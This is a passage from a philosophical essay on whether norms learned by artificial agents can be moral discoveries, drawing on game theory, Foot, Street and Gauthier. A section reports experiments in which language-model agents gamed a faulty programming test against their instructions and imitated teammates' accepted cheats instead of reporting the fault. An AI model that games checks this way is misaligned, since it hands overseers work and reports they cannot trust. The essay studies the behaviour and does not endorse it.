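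Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise a version of this problem even for the naming game. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, they argue that the observed behaviour looks the same as it would if the models were drawing on their training data. The naming game is a classic experiment, so that data may include its usual outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that memorised text cannot fully explain the results, because agents can converge only if they adapt to the choices they encounter during the game. It adds that recognising a game does not prove that a model is using outside knowledge to play it.

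The reply is fairly convincing about letters. A model may have read that groups reach agreement, but it could not learn from this which letter its own group is moving towards. Moral behaviour is a harder case, because a model can learn from human writing which outcome to aim for. If a population of language models always divided food equally, a researcher would have to show that the models would do the same without having read that equal division is fair.

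Researchers can reduce the problem by using unfamiliar rules, as NormGym does, or neutral names for actions, as Tennant and colleagues did when they trained a language model on moral rewards. Neither method removes what the model has learned from reading. The human players of Cleanup also had prior knowledge, from many years of moral education.

### How cheating spreads

Prior reading matters less to the question of how a norm spreads once someone has started it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with language-model agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Agents had instructions not to write code just to pass particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test.

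Most of the experiments, including those reported below, used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated only 7% of the time. Some agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted it.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
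| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat the label as permission, because it suggests what the group tolerates. In support of this, many agents that had seen no cheat still cheated after reading a single sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents may also learn a method from the record, since a teammate's code shows that cheating works, which would help explain why some agents copied even rejected cheats.

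Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, every agent in these networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents worked on two problems in one conversation. Of those shown an accepted cheat during the first, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference almost disappeared. The agents may therefore have acquired something closer to a local custom than a lasting change of character.

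These agents were surely trained on text that calls cheating wrong, and their instructions also included that rule. A worse norm still replaced the stated one. The naming game and the cheating experiments both fit the pattern Vinitsky and colleagues found with punishment, in which agents respond to what their group does or accepts, whether or not it is good.

Language-model agents can also object, which agents in Harvest cannot. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test in the team's chat, cheating fell from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. A message from the cheater defending the cheat made no difference. In another experiment, however, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. These results give some support to Heyes's inclusion of commentary alongside compliance and enforcement, because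 criticism can change what a group does before a practice is officially approved.

One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, resisted entirely and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing an agent reject its group's bad norm, but Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain it. The written rule also supported what the model did, and no teammate punished it for being honest. A harder test would remove the rule from the instructions and have teammates penalise anyone who reported the fault.

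## Whether a learned norm can be a moral discovery

Cheating spread among language-model agents even though their instructions forbade it, so agreement within one group is poor evidence that a practice is right. A defender of moral discovery can accept this and appeal to a different pattern, in which learners that have never met keep arriving at the same norm. The argument has three premises:

1. Learners of different kinds reach similar norms.
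2. The best explanation is a fact about their world, which they have found by trial and error.
3. That fact is a moral fact.

If surveyors measure a mountain with different instruments and get the same height, they have probably found out something about the mountain. Similarly, a norm that different learners arrive at may be a moral discovery. The strongest candidate among learned norms is equal division in the cake game.

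The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* separates two senses of "morality". In the empirical sense, morality is the set of judgments, feelings and behaviour that scientists try to explain. In the normative sense, it is how people ought to live, whatever they currently think. A conventionalist, who regards norms as nothing more than stable ways to coordinate, can agree that trial and error explains why people share and punish, but denies that it reveals how people ought to live.

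### Sharing without resentment

Different learners may reach similar behaviour without reaching norms at all. Philip Kitcher's *Games Social Animals Play* (1999) raised this problem for Skyrms's model of the cake game. Explaining why individuals demand half is different from explaining why they take a special attitude towards others who demand more. A greedy newcomer in a population of fair players soon dies out, but nothing in the model makes the others resent it or treat it differently from anyone else whose interests conflict with theirs. The same problem arises in the commons game, where agents tagged rivals only to get apples.

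D'Arms (2000), in *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?*, made the complaint more specific. He argued that on one plausible conception, morality essentially involves sanctions, and that Skyrms's model does not meet the requirements this sets for an explanation of morality. If the model fully explained morality, morality would just be prudence. People who take more than their share often feel guilty, but in the cake game a player who demands too much loses the cake and learns from the loss, so guilt would have no further role.

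Experiments in which agents punish each other come closer to what D'Arms asked for, because agents are sanctioned for what they did. But Vinitsky and colleagues' agents punish because they are rewarded for agreeing with the group, and they have no separate response to a wrong.

Jason McKenzie Alexander, who had worked with Skyrms on the cake game, concluded in a 2007 book that no model of this type could close the gap. He argued that a modeller can name a strategy "punish" and add as much psychology as they like, but the model will still fit agents that merely act as if they were punishing. For example, people could recite two rules every morning, to punish unfair sharing and to copy any neighbour who is doing better, and follow them because it pays, without feeling anger or guilt. The model would describe these people as well as it describes anyone else. Eckhart Arnold reached a similarly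 sceptical conclusion in 2008.

### A model of anger

Volkov replies to these critics in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, beginning with a definition of morality, which earlier modellers had mostly failed to give. Volkov adopts what the philosopher Jesse Prinz calls epistemic emotionism, the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. Psychologists often describe an emotion by what triggers it and what it inclines a person to do. Unfair treatment, for instance, triggers anger, which inclines people to correct the offender even at some loss to themselves.

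On this conception, having such a motive makes an agent moral, whether or not the agent acts on it. Volkov's example is a dictatorship that forces citizens to inform on their neighbours. The citizens feel terrible guilt and want to stop. Morality is present in this population, but an observer who recorded only behaviour would miss it.

Volkov's model places 200 agents on a network, where they play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. The payoffs are $R=3$, $S=1$, $T=4$ and $P=2$. Some agents are unemotional. The others can become angry, which means that they lose an extra amount $d$ when a partner defects against them and may then punish the partner. Punishing brings satisfaction $\nu$ but costs $\gamma$, and it harms the partner by $\delta$. When an unemotional agent defects against an emotional one that cooperated, they receive:

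| Response | Emotional agent | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | $1-d$ | $4$ |
| Punishment | $1-d+\nu-\gamma$ | $4-\delta$ |

If the emotional agent punishes with probability $p$, the defector earns $4-p\delta$ on average. Cooperation would have earned it 3, so defection earns less than cooperation once $p\delta$ exceeds 1.

Agents regularly switch between cooperating and defecting depending on which earns more, but emotional agents switch to defection only if the gain exceeds $d$. More rarely, agents switch type, which represents natural selection. Some simulations settled into a stable mixture of emotional and unemotional cooperators. Everyone in this population cooperates, but by Volkov's definition it is only partly moral. Others settled into a mixture of emotional cooperators and emotional defectors, which is wholly moral by the same definition.

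Volkov offers the model as a proof of concept and admits that it is a very poor account of real anger; it also leaves out what anger feels like. A critic can still object that the agents follow a script, like a psychopath who has learned to imitate decent people. Volkov answers that this interpretation becomes harder to defend as the mechanism grows more complicated, and suggests that it is already hard to defend for agents run by a neural network.

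That suggestion is premature for reinforcement learners. The agents in Gathering had neural networks, but the chance to eat alone is enough to explain their shooting without assuming anger. A researcher would need to find a mechanism triggered by the violation of a rule. One test would compare an agent's response when a partner breaks a rule with its response when it loses the same number of apples by accident. An agent that punishes only after the violation would have something closer to Volkov's anger.

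The conventionalist can accept all of this. Anger and guilt help sustain useful conventions, and Hume had already explained approval of justice through sympathy. But emotions can also attach to useless rules, as when someone is furious about a broken food taboo. If Volkov's reply succeeds, it improves the explanation of morality in the empirical sense but doesn't settle which rules deserve the anger.

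### From selection to learning

In Volkov's model, agents can change both their strategy and their type. A reinforcement learner can change only its policy, because designers fix its reward function. It may acquire a habit of punishing, but will tend to lose the habit when punishing no longer increases its reward. Kitcher's objection is therefore harder to answer for learners than for evolving populations. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents guilt and envy, which are motives with suitable triggers, but the agents did not learn them. To explain where such motives come from, an experimenter has to add a process that selects among reward functions, as Wang and colleagues did in Cleanup.

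Arnon Levy, in *Game Theory, Indirect Modeling and the Origins of Morality*, grants for the sake of argument that the models explain something closely connected with morality. His objection concerns how their agents learn. Nearly all the models assume success-based learning, in which individuals adopt whatever earns more. People also learn in ways that depend much less on success:

- **Source learning:** they follow parents, teachers, elders or celebrities.
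- **Frequency-based learning:** they do what most people around them do.

Levy cites observations that members of traditional communities watch their elders especially closely and remember more of what they learn from them. He also mentions the near disappearance of religious activity in the Soviet Union, a change that came from the top. If moral change usually happens in these ways, the models describe a world rather different from ours. *Reply to critics* (Skyrms, 1999) had defended the replicator dynamics as a model of cultural evolution by imitation, but Levy asks whether people mainly imitate the successful.

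This criticism does not apply to agents in Harvest. Levy counts reinforcement learning as a form of success-based learning, so an assumption that is doubtful for people is true of these agents by construction. However, the learners in the first premise are therefore less varied than they look, because replicator populations, imitators on a grid and neural networks in Harvest all shift toward behavior that earns higher payoffs.

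Changing how players copy each other in the cake game can change which demand spreads. Suppose everyone on one side of a straight border on a square grid demands 5 dimes and everyone on the other side demands 4. Each player at the border has five neighbours on its own side and three on the other. A border player who demands 5 earns 8 × 5 = 40, while one who demands 4 earns 8 × 4 = 32, so the fair demand of 5 spreads if players copy whoever earns most. If players copy the majority of their neighbours instead, nobody at the border changes, and half the population keeps demanding 4 indefinitely. The language-model agents that copied their teammates' cheating show that not all artificial learners follow payoffs alone.

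Levy also points out that the players in the cake game have little to argue about, since neither baked the cake and neither needs it more. Many real norms take contribution and need into account, and Levy doubts that a model including them would produce equal shares. A harder test of discovery would give one agent a greater need, for example by requiring it to eat seven of every ten apples to stay active while its partner needs only three. If learners still split the apples equally, or let the stronger agent take most of them, the earlier result would reflect their equal positions rather than any sensitivity to what is just.

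A conventionalist would also predict that similar learners develop similar norms. In *Kitcher on Natural Morality*, Binmore treats fairness norms as an evolved response to the problem of choosing among the many equilibria that the folk theorem shows are possible. When agents face the same problem and learn in the same way, they are likely to reach the same solution.

### From reward to obligation

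If very different learners converged on equal division, the explanation would include the facts that equal demands use up the whole cake, that greedy players waste it when they meet, and that neither player has an advantage. These facts hold whatever anyone thinks of them, so the learners' success reflects something real. But the explanation seems complete without adding that equal division is just.

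Some realists hold that moral facts are natural facts, and that the best explanations of certain phenomena need them. Millum (2008), in *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations*, gives a biological account of what morality is for and identifies a natural kind that could play the same explanatory role as moral facts. In the cake game, a realist could likewise identify justice with the facts that make equal division stable and efficient. A conventionalist accepts those facts but sees no reason to call them moral.

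Showing that a norm raises agents' rewards is also different from showing that they ought to follow it. Hume complained about writers who move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. One way to connect the two is to treat reward as what is good for the agent, so that a norm that raises everyone's reward makes everyone better off.

The mathematics of reward makes this difficult. Suppose designers multiply every reward by a positive number $a$ and add a constant $b$ at every step. In a game with no end, the agent's return becomes

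$$V' = aV + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount at every step, does not change which policy has the highest return. An ideal learner therefore behaves the same whether an apple is worth 1 or 1,000, and whether it earns nothing or loses 5 at every step without food. But these changes alter the group's total reward, so comparisons of total reward depend on a scale that designers choose. If designers multiplied the blue group's rewards by ten in Allelopathic Harvest, a blue field would bring the highest total, although each agent's preferences would stay the same.

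Designers also choose which outcomes the reward favors. A designer could reward an agent for destroying the last apple in every patch, and the agent would learn to do so just as readily. The agent has no body to feed, so only the reward makes apples good for it and their destruction bad.

### The needs of a kind of creature

In *Natural goodness*, Philippa Foot argued that a special kind of evaluation applies to living things as such, and denied that a creature's good depends on what it happens to want. In *The Natural*, an interview about the book from Philosophy Experiments, she describes natural goodness as what any living thing "needs for its particular life".

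This evaluation starts from statements about how a kind of creature lives, such as Foot's example "Rabbits are herbivores" (Land, *Natural Goodness in Philippa Foot*). Such a statement describes the kind and supplies a standard for judging its members. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats from the kill but never joins the hunt is defective as a wolf, whatever it prefers. Human beings need to cooperate and to rely on one another's word, so a person who exploits others has a similar defect. Patrick Gorevan (2008) traces this treatment of moral evil as a natural defect to Foot's reading of Aquinas, which links her view to natural law.

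The Philosophers' Magazine article *Philippa Foot* contrasts Foot's approach with a Humean one that starts from whatever a person happens to desire. On the Humean view, someone could be wise and still be more upset by a hole in her dress than by starving children nearby. Aristotelians such as Foot deny this because they think practical wisdom has an objective component. A reward function is a purely Humean starting point. Designers could write one that gave torn clothing more weight than starvation, and training would not correct it.

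Someone who argues that a learned norm can be a moral discovery could use Foot's view to get from facts to obligations, but the view does not extend easily to software. Foot applies natural goodness and defect only to living things. A Harvest agent has no way of life by which to judge it defective, so on her view it has no good for a norm to serve. At most, the agent can stand in for a creature that has needs, with apples representing food.

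Even then, Foot would probably not accept the simulation as evidence about how people should live. *The Grammar of Goodness in Foot's Ethical Naturalism* stresses that she was not trying to derive ethics from biology, least of all from evolutionary biology. John Hacker-Wright complains that many readers ignore her statement that the human good is *sui generis*, or in a class of its own, and treat her theory as an empirical study of human nature. On his reading, we learn what human beings need by understanding human life from within.

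Sanford Levy (2009) objects that natural goodness, even if it is a genuine kind of goodness, cannot support an account of practical rationality or justify the traditional virtues. A rational creature, unlike a wolf, can accept that honesty is part of the normal life of its kind and still ask why it should be honest when lying would serve it better.

The conventionalist answers that no special kind of "ought" is necessary, because shared needs explain why people want similar rules. Someone who wants apples next year has a reason to leave sparse patches alone, and someone who cares about other people has another. An agent that had neither motive would have no such reason, and the conventionalist does not think trial and error could supply one.

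### Norms selected for their payoff

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street (2006) challenges moral discovery more generally. She targets realism, the view that some evaluative truths are independent of all our attitudes. She argues that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. People in most cultures think they have reason to survive, to care for their children and to return favours. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might feel that circumstances sometimes demanded killing another male's offspring, and females might not hold it against them.

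A realist has to say how selection's influence on our values is related to the moral truth. If there is no relation, Street argues, relying on those values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Careful reflection would not fix this, because people can test a moral judgment only against other moral judgments, and selection has influenced those as well.

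The realist can say instead that people evolved to recognise moral truths because recognising them helped their ancestors survive. Street calls this the tracking account and compares it with the adaptive link account. On the adaptive link account, the judgment that one should return a favour links being helped to helping in return, much as a reflex links touching a hot surface to withdrawing the hand. Ancestors who made this judgment did better because of how it led them to act, whether or not it was true.

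Street considers the adaptive link account better on three grounds:

1. It is simpler, because it does not assume that there are independent moral truths.
2. It is clearer about why the judgments were useful.
3. It explains more of them. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. That probably benefited their ancestors, but a realist who rejects the tendency cannot explain it as the recognition of a truth.

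Reinforcement learning fits this description closely, with reward in place of reproductive success. An agent learns to return favours if doing so brings apples, and would learn to betray its partners if that brought more apples.

Learned norms are in one respect more vulnerable to debunking arguments than human values are. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* divides these arguments into a causal premise, that natural selection explains a moral belief, and an epistemic premise, that selection is not guided by moral truth. It questions the causal premise. Richard Joyce, for example, argues that people evolved a special moral sense that helps them resist short-term temptation, and he cites Turiel's findings on the moral/conventional distinction as support. Evidence that this distinction varies between cultures weakens that support. There is no such uncertainty about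 the agents in Harvest, because researchers wrote the reward function and can watch it change the policy.

Some philosophers think realism can survive. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation fail. *Reason monolithism* (2023) finds that T. M. Scanlon's realism needs no tracking relation and so escapes Street's formulation of the dilemma, but that it faces a different version.

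Conventionalists avoid the dilemma because they do not claim that norms correspond to truths independent of everyone's attitudes. For example, the fact that people drive on the right to avoid crashes does not discredit the custom.

### Moral truths as truths about cooperation

Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, accept that moral thinking spread partly because it was useful, but deny that this always counts against its truth. They propose that moral truths are partly facts about cooperation. On their account, a true moral maxim belongs to a set of norms that would bring a group that adopted it large gains from cooperation, and would distribute those gains well enough to keep cooperation stable. Whether a set of norms would do this does not depend on anyone's opinion, so a whole society can be wrong about it. These facts also affect how people's lives go, which explains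 why recognising them would be useful.

Their model for moral knowledge is ancient astronomy. People around the Mediterranean in AD 200 had badly mistaken theories about the heavens, but could still use the stars to navigate and tell the season. Their beliefs worked because many details matched the sky, and would have been different if the sky had been different. Beliefs about witches had no such connection with the world. Even if persecution brought a community together, it would have done so whether the victims were accused of making a pact with the devil or of having tainted blood.

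Sterelny and Fraser place some food taboos between these cases. In certain Amazonian tribes, pregnant women avoid fish that eat other fish. These fish contain high levels of toxins, so the taboo is useful but rigid. The taboo would be more like knowledge if people could recognise the toxin wherever it occurred and always avoided it.

This suggests a test for learned norms. Once a population in Harvest has learned to leave sparse patches alone, the experimenter could make stripped patches grow back quickly and let learning continue. If the restraint disappears when it stops serving the group, and returns when the old growth rule does, it depends on facts about cooperation in the way Sterelny and Fraser require. A convention about berry colour would fail a similar test, because no fact about the field makes red better than green. The rule against eating pink berries would also fail if the poison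 moved to another colour and agents kept punishing those who ate pink ones.

On this account, people can find true norms in several ways. They notice how their actions make others feel, they see how life goes for neighbours who follow different rules, and groups with better norms tend to prosper. True moral beliefs serve as a "fuel for success". For example, someone who understands what makes a person trustworthy chooses better partners, and can improve a family, club or workplace even when they can't influence the wider society.

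People also have strong reasons to share their neighbours' moral mistakes. If local custom forbids men and women to mix, anyone who ignores it becomes unpredictable and attracts criticism. Ancient sailors were under much less pressure to agree with false beliefs about the stars. Sterelny and Fraser therefore claim only a partial vindication of morality. Some norms persist because they help people cooperate, while others mark group membership, solve a coordination problem arbitrarily, or let the powerful exploit the weak.

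Street's paper already contains a reply to theories of this type. Even if moral facts are natural facts, someone has to determine which natural facts they are. Sterelny and Fraser choose facts about cooperation. Creatures descended from something like lions might choose facts about dominance instead. If neither choice is correct independently of the creatures' attitudes, the theory is not realism in Street's sense. If one choice is correct in that way, we can identify it only by relying on values that selection has shaped. Sterelny and Fraser do not claim to answer every question about moral authority. They describe moral authority, if it is anything, as a commitment so deeply built into people that it moves them even when they don't want it to.

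Sterelny and Fraser's theory also has difficulty with how the gains from cooperation are distributed. The unequal division between blue and red agents in the labelled cake game wastes nothing and gives neither side a reason to change, so it seems to be a productive and stable form of cooperation. Sterelny and Fraser require that the gains be "appropriately distributed", and they expect some norms to be instruments of injustice. But if "appropriately" means only that the distribution keeps cooperation stable, the unequal division meets the requirement. If it means more, the theory needs a standard of fairness that does not come from the stability of cooperation.

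A conventionalist can agree with most of this account, and Sterelny and Fraser compare it with conventionalist theories. The blue field that none of Vinitsky and colleagues' agents preferred shows most clearly where the two views still differ. Sterelny and Fraser could say that the agents were following a false norm, because another would have served cooperation better. A conventionalist would call it a bad convention and also recommend switching to the better one. Learners can find facts about what makes cooperation work, so whether they can discover moral truths depends largely on whether those facts count as moral truths.

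### Those who can neither help nor harm

An agent that has nothing to offer and cannot retaliate does not affect whether the others benefit from cooperating. David Gauthier faced this problem in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which derives morality from the bargains that rational, self-interested people would make. He argued that people known to keep fair agreements receive offers of cooperation that known cheats do not, so it is rational to become someone who keeps such agreements.

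In Gauthier's theory, each person gives up as small a share of their largest possible claim as the others' claims allow. When two people divide a fixed amount, this means that they share equally whatever they gain by cooperating. Suppose they can produce 10 together, and that the weaker one would get nothing alone:

| What the stronger could get alone | Gain from cooperating | Stronger receives | Weaker receives |
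|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, the weaker person adds nothing, so there is no gain to share. Gauthier also bars bargainers from counting advantages they obtained by making others worse off. This rules out agreements that rest on past coercion, but it gives nobody a share in what they did not help to produce. Gauthier accepted that a morality of mutual advantage leaves out animals and people with the most severe disabilities.

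In his account of early social life, Kitcher imagines animals competing for food, where the stronger of any two takes everything. Weak animals can respond by forming alliances, whose strength is the sum of their members' strengths. Two animals of strength 3 can together defeat one of strength 5, so even those who would lose every fight alone may get food and allies. But an animal of strength 0 adds nothing to any alliance. Among chimpanzees and bonobos, the youngest depend on support from their mothers and other relatives.

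Those who do have something to offer may still have to accept poor terms. In Kitcher's account, strong animals look for partners that are useful and undemanding. Suppose a weak animal finds a partner three times in a season if it insists on half of each shared catch of 10, and nine times if it accepts 2. It gets 15 in total if it insists on half and 18 if it accepts less. A population could therefore learn to treat its weaker members badly with their full cooperation, and the arrangement could look voluntary to an observer who did not know what alternatives the weaker members had.

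Self-interested agents can have a reason to support powerless ones if they may become powerless themselves. Suppose every agent is powerless for a tenth of its life, and the others each give 1 apple per step to a fund for whoever is currently powerless. Over its life, an agent gives an average of 0.9 apples per step. It gains from the rule if the support is worth more than 9 apples per step to it while it is powerless, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. That is likely if food matters much more to a starving agent than to a well-fed one. Self-interested agents might then keep the rule, provided that anyone who refused to contribute would lose the support later. But they would have no self-interested reason to support an agent they could recognise as having always been powerless, because none of them could ever be in its position.

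Allen Buchanan and other critics conclude that mutual advantage is the wrong basis for justice. In their view, we owe people justice because of what they are, regardless of their ability to contribute. Buchanan adds that this ability depends partly on the form of cooperation a society has chosen. Someone who cannot climb stairs may be unable to work in one building but able to work in another, so a society's more powerful members help decide who counts as a contributor.

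A conventionalist can reply, as Hume did, that people protect the powerless out of humanity and can create conventions that make the protection reliable. Parents can bargain on behalf of children, and people who care about animals can insist on laws against cruelty. This explains why many societies protect those who cannot protect themselves, but the protection then depends on whether somebody with power happens to care. If the powerless have moral claims of their own, self-interested learners could learn everything about how to benefit from cooperation in their world and still have no reason to respect those claims.
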